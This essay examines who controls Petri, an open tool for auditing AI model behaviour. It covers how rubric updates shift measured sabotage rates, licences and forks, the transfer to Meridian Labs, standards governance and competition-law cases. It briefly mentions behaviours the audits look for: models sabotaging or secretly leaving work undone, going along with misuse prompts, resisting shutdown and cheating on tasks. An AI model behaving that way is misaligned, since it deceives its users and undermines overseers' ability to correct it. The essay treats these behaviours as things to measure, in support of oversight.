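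Refusals and blocks interrupted the work of Slater and colleagues, which is some evidence that depending on other companies' models can disrupt audits, although they were independent researchers rather than competing developers. A developer in the same position could switch to open-weight judges, as the researchers did, or use its own model and accept the risk of favouritism. xAI does not name the auditor or judge it used, so it is unknown whether it paid a competitor for either.

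Regulators' familiarity with a tool could matter more in the long run, because it lets officials understand the tool's output and compare it with earlier results. AISI has used Petri to test several models and knows its weaknesses well. But AISI is a research institute and cannot block a release or order a developer to run a test.

The EU's AI Office has such powers, but its model evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small has good reason to use existing software instead of writing its own, but it is unknown whether it uses Petri. If it did, developers would probably run Petri themselves before submitting a model.

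Outside graders do not yet seem to expect companies to use Petri. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using model cards and other evidence. The indicators include benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, but none mentions Petri. xAI received a D- for risk assessment in July, three months after publishing its Petri-based results. The reviewers complained of large gaps in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research, an ability Petri was not designed to measure.

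Graders also take their expectations from regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares each company's testing with an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice. The appendix requires methods that bring out a model's full abilities, for instance by giving it suitable tools and more time to reason. A developer could meet this requirement with any testing tool that brought out those abilities well.

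Organisations other than AI developers compete for the same influence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample compliance document based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. A developer that started from this template would take much of the structure of its safety case from METR, even if it later used Petri for some of the tests.

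### When a rubric update doubles the sabotage rate

Suppose several developers audit their models with the same version of a Petri-like tool, and all of them install an update that changes its sabotage rubric. The old rubric counts sabotage only when the model damages the work it was given. The new one also counts cases where the model secretly leaves part of the work undone. The update doubles every developer's measured sabotage rate, from 4% to 8%, although no model has changed.

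Lab A keeps using the same version of the tool, so it still reports 4%. Lab B installs updates automatically and now reports 8%. The two models behave identically, but a customer who compares the reports would conclude that Lab B's model is twice as likely to sabotage its work. Lab B would also appear to have let its safety standards slip since its last report.

With 1,000 independent audits in each report, the standard error of the difference between 4% and 8% is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance would not explain the four-point jump. With only 100 audits in each report, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, and Lab B might wrongly attribute the rise to chance.

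If Lab B has kept its old transcripts, it can find the real cause by having the judge rescore them with the new rubric, which takes much less work than running new audits. It can also score the new transcripts with the old rubric. The table shows what Lab B would find if its new model behaved the same as the old one, or if the new model were safer.

| Transcripts from | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
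| Lab B's previous model | 4% | 8% |
| A new model that behaves the same | 4% | 8% |
| A new model that is safer | 3% | 6% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of the model, and reading across a row shows the effect of the rubric. If the new model is safer, the rate falls by a quarter under either rubric, but Lab B's published rate still rises from 4% to 6%, which looks like a 50% increase in sabotage.

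This check works only if Lab B can still use the same judge. Otherwise, Lab B cannot fully separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the new judge.

Lab A's results are consistent, but its test does not detect when a model secretly leaves work undone. If experts regard the new rubric as a clear improvement, the AI Office could question whether the old one still reflects the state of the art. Keeping the same version makes results comparable over time, but a developer that never updates may consistently measure the wrong thing. The best policy is to keep the version fixed for each report and publish results from both the old and new versions when it changes.

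The developer has to explain the change, whoever caused it. Article 55 places its duties on the company that provides the model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories to the Code must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These provisions do not require the tool's steward to explain a score that a developer reports.

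SB 53 also puts the burden on the developer. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Lab A advertised that its sabotage rate was half its competitors' while knowing they used a stricter rubric, it might struggle to rely on this exception. If Lab B's published framework specified the new rubric and the lab went back to the old one to improve its score, it might have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

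The effect would be greater if a safety framework set a numerical limit. Suppose Lab B had promised to delay any model with a sabotage rate above 5%. After the rubric update, it would have to delay a model that had met the limit a week earlier. The Future of Life Institute urges several leading developers to adopt measurable limits, which would make their promises easier to check. But a limit is of little use unless the framework also specifies the scenarios, rubric and judge used to measure the rate. Otherwise, the steward could in effect tighten or loosen a rival's safety policy by editing a file in the tool.

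### What rivals gain in return

A developer that adopts a competitor's free tool may gain more freedom than it loses. It can read the code, remove what it dislikes and stop using the tool whenever it wants. Building its own tool would give it full control of the design, but would cost more and produce results that outsiders had less reason to trust. If no developer offered a workable test, a regulator might eventually impose one that developers could not edit.

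On this view, xAI has used Anthropic's work for its own purposes. It took a tested method, changed the scenarios and made the simulated situations more realistic. It could also tell readers that its audit was based on Petri 2.0, which gives the results some of Anthropic's credibility. Anthropic gained no veto over what xAI measured or how it described the results.

A demanding public tool can also improve a developer's weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an overall grade of F in July 2026 and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Yet xAI published its finding that the new Grok more often went along with system prompts that encouraged misuse. Outsiders can use that finding to hold the company to account. xAI might have published something similar without Petri, but a ready-made method made it easier.

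Free software is not enough by itself, however. Petri had been available for about eight months when the institute finished collecting evidence in June, yet Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F for risk assessment. Some of them may have run audits privately, but they did not publish enough to persuade the reviewers. Making the tool free will not change the mind of a developer that doesn't want to test its models or publish the results.

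The freedom to edit can also weaken the test. A developer could remove the scenarios in which its model behaves worst and still truthfully describe the audit as based on Petri. Readers could detect this only if the developer published its scenarios or let an outside evaluator inspect them. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but not to publish the scenarios.

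## Forks, licences and transfer to a nonprofit as limits on control

A developer that adopts a rival's tool is less exposed to the rival's decisions if it can fork the tool. The licence determines whether it may do so, but the developer may still decide that a fork would take too much work or money. The releasing firm can also give up control, as Anthropic did when it transferred Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026.

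### What the licences allow

Petri has an MIT licence, according to its listing on SourceForge, which hosts open-source software. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the software for any purpose, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The software comes with no warranty, so adopters use it at their own risk. Inspect, the harness that Petri runs on, has the same licence, according to the European Commission's Interoperable Europe website.

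Petri's steward is the organisation that decides what goes into the official version. If it adds a scenario that xAI considers unfair, xAI can delete the scenario from its copy, stay with the previous version or publish a competing edition. xAI needs no permission and can keep its changes secret. The steward could put future versions under a stricter licence, but the MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing copies that people already have.

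The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-safeguard, gives much the same freedom. Adopters that share a modified copy must mark the files they changed. The MIT licence does not mention patents, but Apache 2.0 gives adopters a licence to the contributors' patents on the software. Adopters lose that patent licence if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the software.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, which covers Llama Guard 4, also lets adopters modify and share the weights, but with conditions:

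- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.
- Adopters must obey Meta's acceptable use policy. For Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, the policy withholds the licence from companies based in the EU.
- Anyone who shares a modified model must display "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama".
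- If an adopter breaks the terms, Meta can end its licence, and the adopter must then delete the model.

The user limit affects only the largest companies, including some of Meta's main rivals. Google, for example, would need Meta's permission to filter its own services with Llama Guard 4. A small American company could use the model without asking, but would still have to follow Meta's use policy in any fork it made.

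### What a fork costs

The owner of a fork takes over maintenance from the steward. Between versions 3.0.0 and 3.0.9 of Petri, Meridian Labs fixed several faults that appeared only with particular commercial models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok rejected the format the auditor used to describe its invented tools. Another fix stopped audits from crashing when the judge refused to score a transcript. The owner of an older fork would have to make these fixes too.

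The owner of a fork could copy the official fixes for free, but copying gets harder as the two versions diverge. In version 3.0.4, Meridian Labs reorganised how the auditor and target exchange messages and removed several components, so later fixes may not work in a fork of an earlier version.

Maintaining a collection of tests takes more than programming. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of work on Inspect Evals, which then had more than 70 tests from outside contributors. The work required organising the contributors, finding ways to compare models statistically and checking that results were reproducible. The project appealed for money on Manifund even though its users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR.

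Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the group gave up its own evaluation harness in November 2024. Apollo expected to lose some control, wait longer for new features and spend weeks moving its existing tests. It switched anyway, after a three-month trial, because it did not want to keep solving problems that others were also solving, and because converting its tests for partners who used different software had been painful. An organisation that forked Inspect would take on that duplicated work and conversion again.

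A fork also costs comparability if its owner changes the scenarios or the rubric, though not necessarily if the owner only repairs faults.

In a hypothetical case, ten developers use the same testing tool, and the steward makes a change that costs each of them $60,000 a year in extra work. A fork without the change would cost $200,000 a year to maintain, split equally among the developers that use it. Each developer using the fork would also lose $10,000 a year for every developer that kept the original tool, because the two could no longer compare results.

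| Developers that leave | Maintenance, each | Lost comparability, each | Total, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| 5 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 6 | $33,000 | $40,000 | $73,000 |
| 7 | $29,000 | $30,000 | $59,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

A developer that left alone would pay $290,000 to avoid a cost of $60,000, so the steward can ignore its threat to leave. Leaving saves money only if at least seven developers leave together. All ten would gain from leaving together, but each has reason to wait until six others have committed, so the fork may never start.

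AI coding tools could make a fork much cheaper to maintain, but they would not restore the comparability lost by forking. Even if maintenance were free, at least five developers would have to leave the original tool together before any of them benefited.

Users sometimes move to a fork together. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database, replaced its permissive licence with more restrictive terms. About a week later, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis began offering an open-source licence again in May 2025. Valkey's supporters had plenty of engineers, and a forked database works just as well for a company whose competitors use something else, whereas a forked safety test loses some of its value when competitors use a different one.

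xAI and Google DeepMind have already accepted most of the cost of leaving, because they wrote their own scenarios and maintain their own tools. A change to Petri's defaults would hardly affect them. It would matter more to a small developer that runs the official version unaltered, and that developer is also the least able to maintain a fork.

### How Anthropic handed over Petri

Anthropic announced the transfer together with Petri 3.0. It wrote that the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Mitchell (2026) noted in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic was giving up direct control of a tool it uses to assess its own models.

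Meridian Labs already worked closely with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Inspect* documentation lists the two organisations as joint developers of the harness. According to AISI, they also worked together on Scout, a tool for analysing test transcripts. CAISI, part of NIST, advised on Scout's design.

Meridian Labs says Petri is now a joint project with AISI's red team. So AISI, which had adapted Petri for its own tests, now helps develop it for everyone. This gives a government body some influence over the tool, but it is unclear how the two organisations divide the work and which of them makes the final decisions.

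Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Petri's documentation covers who funds Meridian Labs, who sits on its board or how it will handle disagreements about Petri. These details matter because a nonprofit that got most of its income from one AI developer might hesitate to add scenarios that embarrassed that developer. There is no evidence that Anthropic has such influence over Meridian Labs, but a sceptical rival would want to check the nonprofit's accounts.

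Meridian Labs publishes new versions from its own repository and keeps Petri 2.0 available separately. The older version is useful because some software written for 2.0 will not work with 3.0, and because a developer may want to compare a new model with one it audited earlier.

Petri's version numbers are a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. Version 3.0.4 changed the interface for custom targets, and 3.0.9 changed how the judge handles conversations with several branches, although many software projects reserve the last digit for small fixes that don't disrupt users. The changelog includes no estimate of how these changes affect scores. A developer that reports using "Petri 3.0" may therefore leave out a detail that affected its results.

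### What moved and what stayed

| Source of influence | Position after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Repository and official releases | Meridian Labs controls them |
| Development | Meridian Labs and AISI's red team share it |
| Default scenarios and rubric | Meridian Labs can change them, but Anthropic wrote most of them |
| Knowledge of the design | Anthropic's researchers still have it |
| Auditor and judge models | Users choose, but the sample commands use Claude |
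| Weight as a user | Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic has lost its most direct powers over the tool. It now needs another organisation's cooperation to add a scenario to the official version or to release an update just before a rival's launch.

Anthropic's earlier decisions still shape the tool. The changelog up to version 3.0.9 lists no revisions to the default scenarios or scoring dimensions. Meridian Labs has good reason to leave them alone, since each revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Anthropic's view of good behaviour could therefore remain the default for years, even if Anthropic does nothing.

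Some newer material treats the main developers more evenly. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the add-on that tests a model inside its real software, works with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has its own scenarios, on topics such as resisting shutdown and cheating on tasks, but scores them with Petri's standard rubric unless the user chooses another. Its sample command uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a transcript of the same model. Users can easily choose a different judge, which is advisable given the evidence that some judges favour their own developer's models.

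Anthropic may also keep some influence by using Petri heavily. Apollo Research found that Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many of the features it wanted by the next morning. If Petri's maintainers are as responsive, a company that audits every new model will get much of what it asks for, even with no formal role. A rival could gain similar influence by using the official version heavily and reporting problems, but xAI and Google DeepMind have less reason to do so while they maintain their own tools.

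### What happened when Meta gave up PyTorch

The best evidence on such transfers comes from PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. Meta launched it in 2016 and moved it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) to keep investing in PyTorch and using it as its main framework. The Decoder reported that the move would not change the code or the way developers worked.

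PyTorch was already open source, so its transfer to a nonprofit changed who controlled it but not what users could do with their copies. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) used the transfer to isolate the effect of control. They tracked 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and identified which worked for Meta or 72 other important companies.

After the transfer, participation by the outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's rose at first and then dropped sharply. The two changes largely offset each other, so the total number of contributors increased only slightly.

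The lasting increase in contributions came entirely from chip makers. Yue and Nagle attribute this to "hold-up", the risk that a company invests in something another company controls and then has to accept worse terms. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips, and much of that code is useless for anything else. If Meta later changed PyTorch in a way that suited other hardware, the chip maker could lose its investment. Application developers and cloud providers, which mainly use PyTorch, faced less of this risk and contributed at about the same rate as before. This difference remained when Yue and Nagle used contributors to TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, as a comparison group.

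The 25% rise started from a low base. The 72 companies made about 7% of all code changes during the study, while Meta made over 70%. PyTorch likewise described Meta as the largest contributor when it announced the move. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no role in the study.

Rival AI developers resemble PyTorch's users more than its chip makers. They run Petri on their own models, and the large developers could replace it. The theory that Yue and Nagle use predicts that a company with good alternatives will fear hold-up less, so there is little reason to expect OpenAI or Google DeepMind to start contributing because Anthropic has stepped back. A small evaluation company that built its business on Petri would be closer to a chip maker, and the transfer might encourage it to invest more.

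The drop in Meta's participation shows a risk for Petri. If Anthropic's researchers also moved to other work, Meridian Labs and AISI would have to replace them or let the scenarios go out of date. The study is less useful for judging Anthropic's stated reason for the transfer, because it measured code contributions rather than whether people trusted the project more.

### Petri against the tests for a consensus standard

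Meta's rivals gained seats on PyTorch's governing board when the project moved to a nonprofit foundation. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first board had representatives of Meta and eight other organisations, including Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Board members vote on PyTorch's strategic direction, while technical decisions are made separately. The PyTorch Foundation says that the maintainers of a project it hosts continue to oversee the project after handing over its assets.

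Anthropic announced nothing similar for Petri. The table scores the arrangement against the five attributes in Circular A-119.

| Attribute | What is known about Petri | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone can read and copy the code, but there are no published terms for taking part in decisions | Partly met |
| Balance | No AI developer controls the tool, but only Meridian Labs and AISI have a documented role | Not shown |
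| Due process | Users can see what changed after a release, but there is no documented notice or comment period | Not shown |
| Appeals | No documented procedure | Not shown |
| Consensus | No documented rule requires general agreement | Not shown |

Petri is therefore still a candidate for a de facto standard, not a consensus standard. The transfer ended Anthropic's sole control, the clearest obstacle to balance, but it did not create a procedure to replace it, so a developer with a complaint has to rely on the goodwill of Meridian Labs and AISI. That may work well in practice. Apollo Research disagreed with some of Inspect's design decisions but felt that the developers took its objections seriously.

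Maintainers may also restrict participation as a project grows. The team behind Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* now accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Others can report a problem and upload records that demonstrate it, but they cannot submit a fix. Such a policy can save a small team a lot of reviewing, but it makes the project less open.

A balanced Petri board would need members with no model to sell, such as independent researchers, customers and public bodies, as well as AI developers. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI held most of the seats, they could agree to drop scenarios that made all their models look bad. Copying PyTorch's board would not solve this problem, because PyTorch is not a test on which its board members compete.

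Meridian Labs could limit the delay by using a formal procedure only for the default scenarios and rubric, which involve the most judgement. It might publish proposed changes a month in advance, answer objections in writing and let an independent panel hear appeals, while continuing to fix bugs as they appear. If a dispute dragged on, adopters could keep using the existing defaults.

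## When control of a de facto standard breaks competition law

Anthropic chose to hand Petri to a nonprofit, but a developer that keeps control of a widely used safety tool may face limits from competition law. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids firms to "monopolize" a market, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to abuse a dominant position. Both rules are aimed at firms with great market power, and neither makes it unlawful merely to own the tool that everyone uses. The leading cases concern ski tickets, drug sales data and phones, so it is uncertain how courts would apply them to a tool that tests AI models.

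### Why giving a tool away is rarely unlawful

A company that sells testing software might complain that an AI developer is driving it out of business by giving away a similar tool. Daniel Wallace made this kind of complaint about Linux, the free operating system. He wanted to sell a competing system and sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell, which distributed Linux under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets people share modified versions only if those versions are free too.

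Writing for a federal appeals court in *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business*, Easterbrook (2006) rejected the claim. In predatory pricing, a firm charges low prices, competitors leave because they can no longer make a profit, and the firm then charges monopoly prices to recover its losses. The law targets that final step, which the GPL rules out by keeping every later version free. Easterbrook added that people will pay for better software even when a free substitute exists, noting that Microsoft Office had many more users than the free Open Office.

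This reasoning gives Petri less protection, because its MIT licence does not require later versions to be free. Easterbrook pointed out that Apple could charge for Mac OS X because it had built the system on a variant of Unix outside the GPL. Similarly, a developer could give away an MIT-licensed tool until commercial competitors gave up, and then charge for the next version.

The free version would still limit the price. Suppose a developer loses $3 million by giving its tool away, and its ten users could maintain the old version themselves for $20,000 a year each. If the new version is worth $30,000 a year more to each user than the old one, the developer can charge each user at most $50,000 a year, or $500,000 in total. It would need at least six years to recover its losses, even if the new version cost nothing to maintain and no competitor appeared.

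### The limited American duty to deal with rivals

American firms are generally free to choose whom they do business with, even if they have a monopoly. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985).

Aspen, a resort in Colorado, had four ski mountains. One company, Ski Co., came to own three of them, and Highlands owned the fourth. In most years since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a six-day ticket that covered every mountain, and the owners usually divided the revenue according to use. In 1978 Ski Co. offered to continue only if Highlands accepted a fixed share of 12.5%, well below its historical average. A Ski Co. director later admitted advocating an offer that Highlands "could not accept". After the joint ticket ended, Ski Co. refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market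 share fell from 20.5% in the 1976–77 season to 11% four years later. A jury found that Ski Co. had broken the law, and the Supreme Court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, a local telephone company, to share its network with competitors, and a competitor's customer sued because Verizon had allegedly been slow to fill competitors' orders. The court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, it did not sell the shared services to the public, and regulators had already penalised it. The court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It warned that forced sharing can discourage investment, that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that compulsory negotiations can help competitors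 collude.

An AI developer that has always kept its testing tool private therefore faces little risk under this rule. A developer that shares a tool and then stops looks more like Ski Co., because it began sharing by choice. But the Supreme Court was suspicious of Ski Co. partly because the company turned down money. A developer that stops giving away software may simply want to stop paying to maintain it. Its motive would look worse if it sold the new version to everyone else and refused rivals who offered the same price.

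### When European law can require a licence

The European Court of Justice's 2004 judgment in *IMS Health* concerned a de facto standard that had spread much as a free safety tool does. IMS sold data on drug sales in Germany, reported using a map of 1,860 areas called "bricks". It gave the map to pharmacies and doctors' surgeries for free. Drug companies adapted their computer systems to the map and suggested improvements through a working group that IMS had set up. A competitor tried to sell data based on 2,201 areas, but potential customers were reluctant to change. When the competitor switched to a map very similar to IMS's, IMS enforced its copyright.

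The court held that a dominant firm's refusal to license its copyright is not an abuse in itself. It can become one if the protected work is indispensable to anyone who wants to compete and three further conditions hold:

- The company asking for the licence intends to offer a new product or service that the owner does not offer and that customers might want.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.
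- The refusal would eliminate all competition in the market that depends on the work.

A work is not indispensable if competitors have an alternative, even a less advantageous one, or could reasonably create one. In deciding this, a court must consider how much customers helped to develop the work and what it would cost them to switch. IMS and its competitor disagreed about how much customers had helped. IMS described the working group as essentially a marketing device and said that the group's proposals had affected fewer than 10% of the areas. The competitor argued that the group had played an important part in drawing the map.

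A developer that invites rivals to write scenarios for its tool could strengthen their case for a licence later, because they are more likely to depend on a tool they helped to shape. But adopters of an MIT-licensed tool already have a licence for the existing version, so they would need this rule only for something the developer had held back.

In *IMS Health*, the court set out a test but left the German court to decide whether IMS failed it on the facts. In 2001, the European Commission had ordered IMS to grant licences, but the EU courts suspended the order, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003 because the matter was no longer urgent.

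### Platforms built for other companies

In February 2025, the same court, now usually called the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made some claims easier to prove. The case involved Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel asked Google to make the system work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it €102 million.

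The CJEU's *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains that a dominant firm can abuse its position by refusing an app access to its platform, even if the app could survive without it. The refusal can be an abuse if the firm developed the platform for others to use and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The firm can justify refusing if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the work needed to provide access within a reasonable time, though it may be able to charge for it. Conventus Law reports that Italy's highest administrative court largely confirmed the decision against Google in October 2025 but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine.

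In *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025) conclude that a dominant company is likely to break the law if it gives outsiders access and later hinders particular ones, a conclusion that matters for open tools.

It is harder to say which products count as built for others. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* observes that Facebook and the first iPhone started out largely closed to outside developers, and that almost every platform now relies on them. The paper argues that courts should apply the ruling only to digital platforms, because a wider rule could discourage investment elsewhere, but acknowledges that the CJEU's wording seems to reach further. A safety tool could be classified either way, because its developer may have written it for its own models and then published it with instructions for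 outsiders.

The Android Auto ruling fits a hosted service better than downloadable code. Google, for instance, decides which companies' watermarks its SynthID website can detect. An image-generation company whose watermark Google refused to include could cite the ruling, but it would first have to show that Google dominated a relevant market.

### Google's restrictions on Android forks

A dominant firm can break competition law by restricting what its users do with competing versions of its software, even if the code is open. The CJEU announced on 2 July 2026 that it had dismissed Google's appeal and upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for practices involving its Android phone system (*Google Android*, 2026).

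Google publishes Android's source code, so anyone can make a fork. But phone manufacturers also wanted Google's app store and search app, which are not open. To get them, a manufacturer had to promise not to sell any device with an incompatible fork, even a device without Google's apps. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) recounts that six of the largest manufacturers refused to make devices for Amazon's fork, Fire OS, and told Amazon they were worried about breaching their agreements with Google.

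The European Commission accepted that Google could insist on compatibility for devices that carried Google's apps. It objected only to the ban on selling other devices that ran incompatible forks. Google argued that it needed the ban to protect its reputation, but a lower EU court found that it had not shown why a less restrictive measure, such as reserving the name "Android" for approved devices, would fail. Google also complained that others would benefit from its technology without paying for it. The lower court replied that this was inherent in Google's decision to publish the code. The CJEU left these findings in place because it hears appeals only on points of law.

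The CJEU also held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened to the market without the restrictions. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make abuse easier to prove.

### A hypothetical tool with nine users in ten

Suppose Lab A releases a testing tool under the MIT licence, and nine of the ten leading AI developers adopt it. Lab A still maintains the tool and competes with the other developers to sell AI models.

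The tool's share of users does not prove that Lab A has market power. The tool is free, and developers can run several tools at once, so they could leave if Lab A treated them badly. Lab A would have much more power if large customers refused to buy any model that lacked a score from the latest official version of the tool.

A court would also have to consider two markets, one for testing tools and one for AI models. Lab A might dominate the first but have only a small share of the second. It could still be liable in Europe, where the Android case partly concerned Google's use of its power over app stores to protect its search business.

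### Closing the next version to rivals

Lab A now releases version 4 to customers and independent evaluators, but not to competing developers. If customers ask for version 4 scores, those developers could lose sales.

Lab A's best defence is that its rivals can keep using the open version 3 or develop it further at their own expense, so version 4 is probably not indispensable under *IMS Health*. This defence would be weaker if customers refused to accept version 3 scores. It would also be less useful under the Android Auto ruling, which does not require indispensability. That ruling may apply because Lab A designed earlier versions for others to use and now excludes only its competitors.

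In the United States, a rival's claim would have to fit the narrow *Aspen Skiing* exception. The claim would be stronger if the rival had offered to pay what Lab A's customers paid and Lab A had refused.

Lab A could argue that it must keep the new scenarios secret because rivals might train their models on them. That risk is real, but Lab A could also train its own models on them. If this were its true reason for withholding the scenarios, Lab A could let an independent evaluator hold them and test every developer's models, including Lab A's.

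### Making access depend on not using a competing tool

Suppose instead that Lab A offers version 4 to everyone who promises not to use any competing testing tool. This is the riskiest of the three changes, because it resembles both the Android restrictions and the conduct in *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), where a newspaper refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court treated the refusal as an unlawful attempt to monopolise.

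The condition could force a competing tool to close even though developers wanted to use it. If that tool needs five of the ten developers to cover its costs and six accept Lab A's condition, it has at most four possible users left and will probably close. Without the condition, all ten might have run both tools.

Version 3 does little to help here, because although Lab A cannot add the condition to copies it has already released, the competing tool still loses the users who want version 4. Google lost its case even though Android's code was open throughout the infringement.

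Lab A could say that it wants comparable results, but it could get them without banning developers from running other tests as well. It could let developers call a score a "version 4" result only if they had used the official scenarios, rubric and judge. That would resemble the compatibility rules that the Commission accepted for phones with Google's apps.

### Changing the rubric to favour the firm's own model

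In the last case, everyone can use version 4, but Lab A has changed its definition of sabotage. The new rubric counts any file deletion the model makes without first asking permission. Lab A has already trained its model to ask, so its sabotage rate stays at 6%, while Lab B's rises from 6% to 12%.

*Aspen Skiing* and *IMS Health* are little help to Lab B because Lab A has not refused to deal with anyone. In the closest European precedent, the Google Shopping case, Google favoured its own price comparison service in search results. As *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* explains, favouring its own service was inconsistent with the purpose of a general search engine, which is to show the most relevant results first. Lab B could argue that favouring Lab A's model is just as inconsistent with the purpose of a shared test. But Lab A cannot make anyone accept the new definition,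 whereas Google controlled what its users saw.

Lab B would have to show that customers relied on the new scores and bought fewer of its models because of them. Lab A would reply that an AI agent should ask before deleting files, which is a reasonable view. The court might then look for evidence of Lab A's motive. In the Android case, Google's internal documents helped show that it intended to keep incompatible forks out of the market. A message proposing the new definition because it would hurt Lab B would damage Lab A's defense, while research on accidental deletions done before the training began would support it.

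With the open version, Lab B can publish its scores under both the old and new rubrics, as it can after any rubric update. This remedy may be quicker and more effective than a lawsuit.

### Whether a committee would be neutral

In the game with two labs, the committee was equally likely to choose either lab's tool. Real committees may favor one side. The US Supreme Court has decided two cases in which companies used respected standards bodies against a competitor.

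*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market but had lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether the code allowed such a delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who therefore answered a question he had helped write. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not comply. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

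*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the pipes that protect electrical wiring. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association had supported a proposal to allow plastic pipes in the association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel pipe makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which American antitrust law generally permits, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense.

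The five attributes in Circular A-119 show where each process failed.

| Attribute | *Hydrolevel* | *Allied Tube* |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Hydrolevel did not know about the inquiry | Open membership let the steel companies bring in voters |
| Balance | An executive of the dominant company helped to lead the subcommittee | Recruits from one side decided the vote |
| Due process | The chairman could reply without consulting the subcommittee | The association followed its written rules |
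| Appeals | Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the same subcommittee | The board rejected an appeal because nobody had broken the rules |
| Consensus | One person drafted the first answer | A majority of four overturned the expert panel's recommendation |

An AI testing committee could have similar problems. Many of the people who understand these tests work for the companies whose models are being tested, and someone has to interpret the rubric between formal revisions. A member from Lab A might be asked whether an unusual action by Lab B's model counts as sabotage. The committee could reduce the danger by excluding members from decisions that affect their employers, publishing every interpretation and limiting each company's votes. It would also need to look for hidden ties, since Lab A could pay for consultants or academics to attend.

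A company that wants to misuse a committee does face one legal disadvantage. American law treats competitors who act together more strictly than a firm that acts alone, and a victim of an unlawful agreement does not have to prove that anyone had a monopoly. Lab B might therefore have a stronger claim if several rivals conspired to get a biased rubric through a committee than if Lab A had written the same rubric alone.
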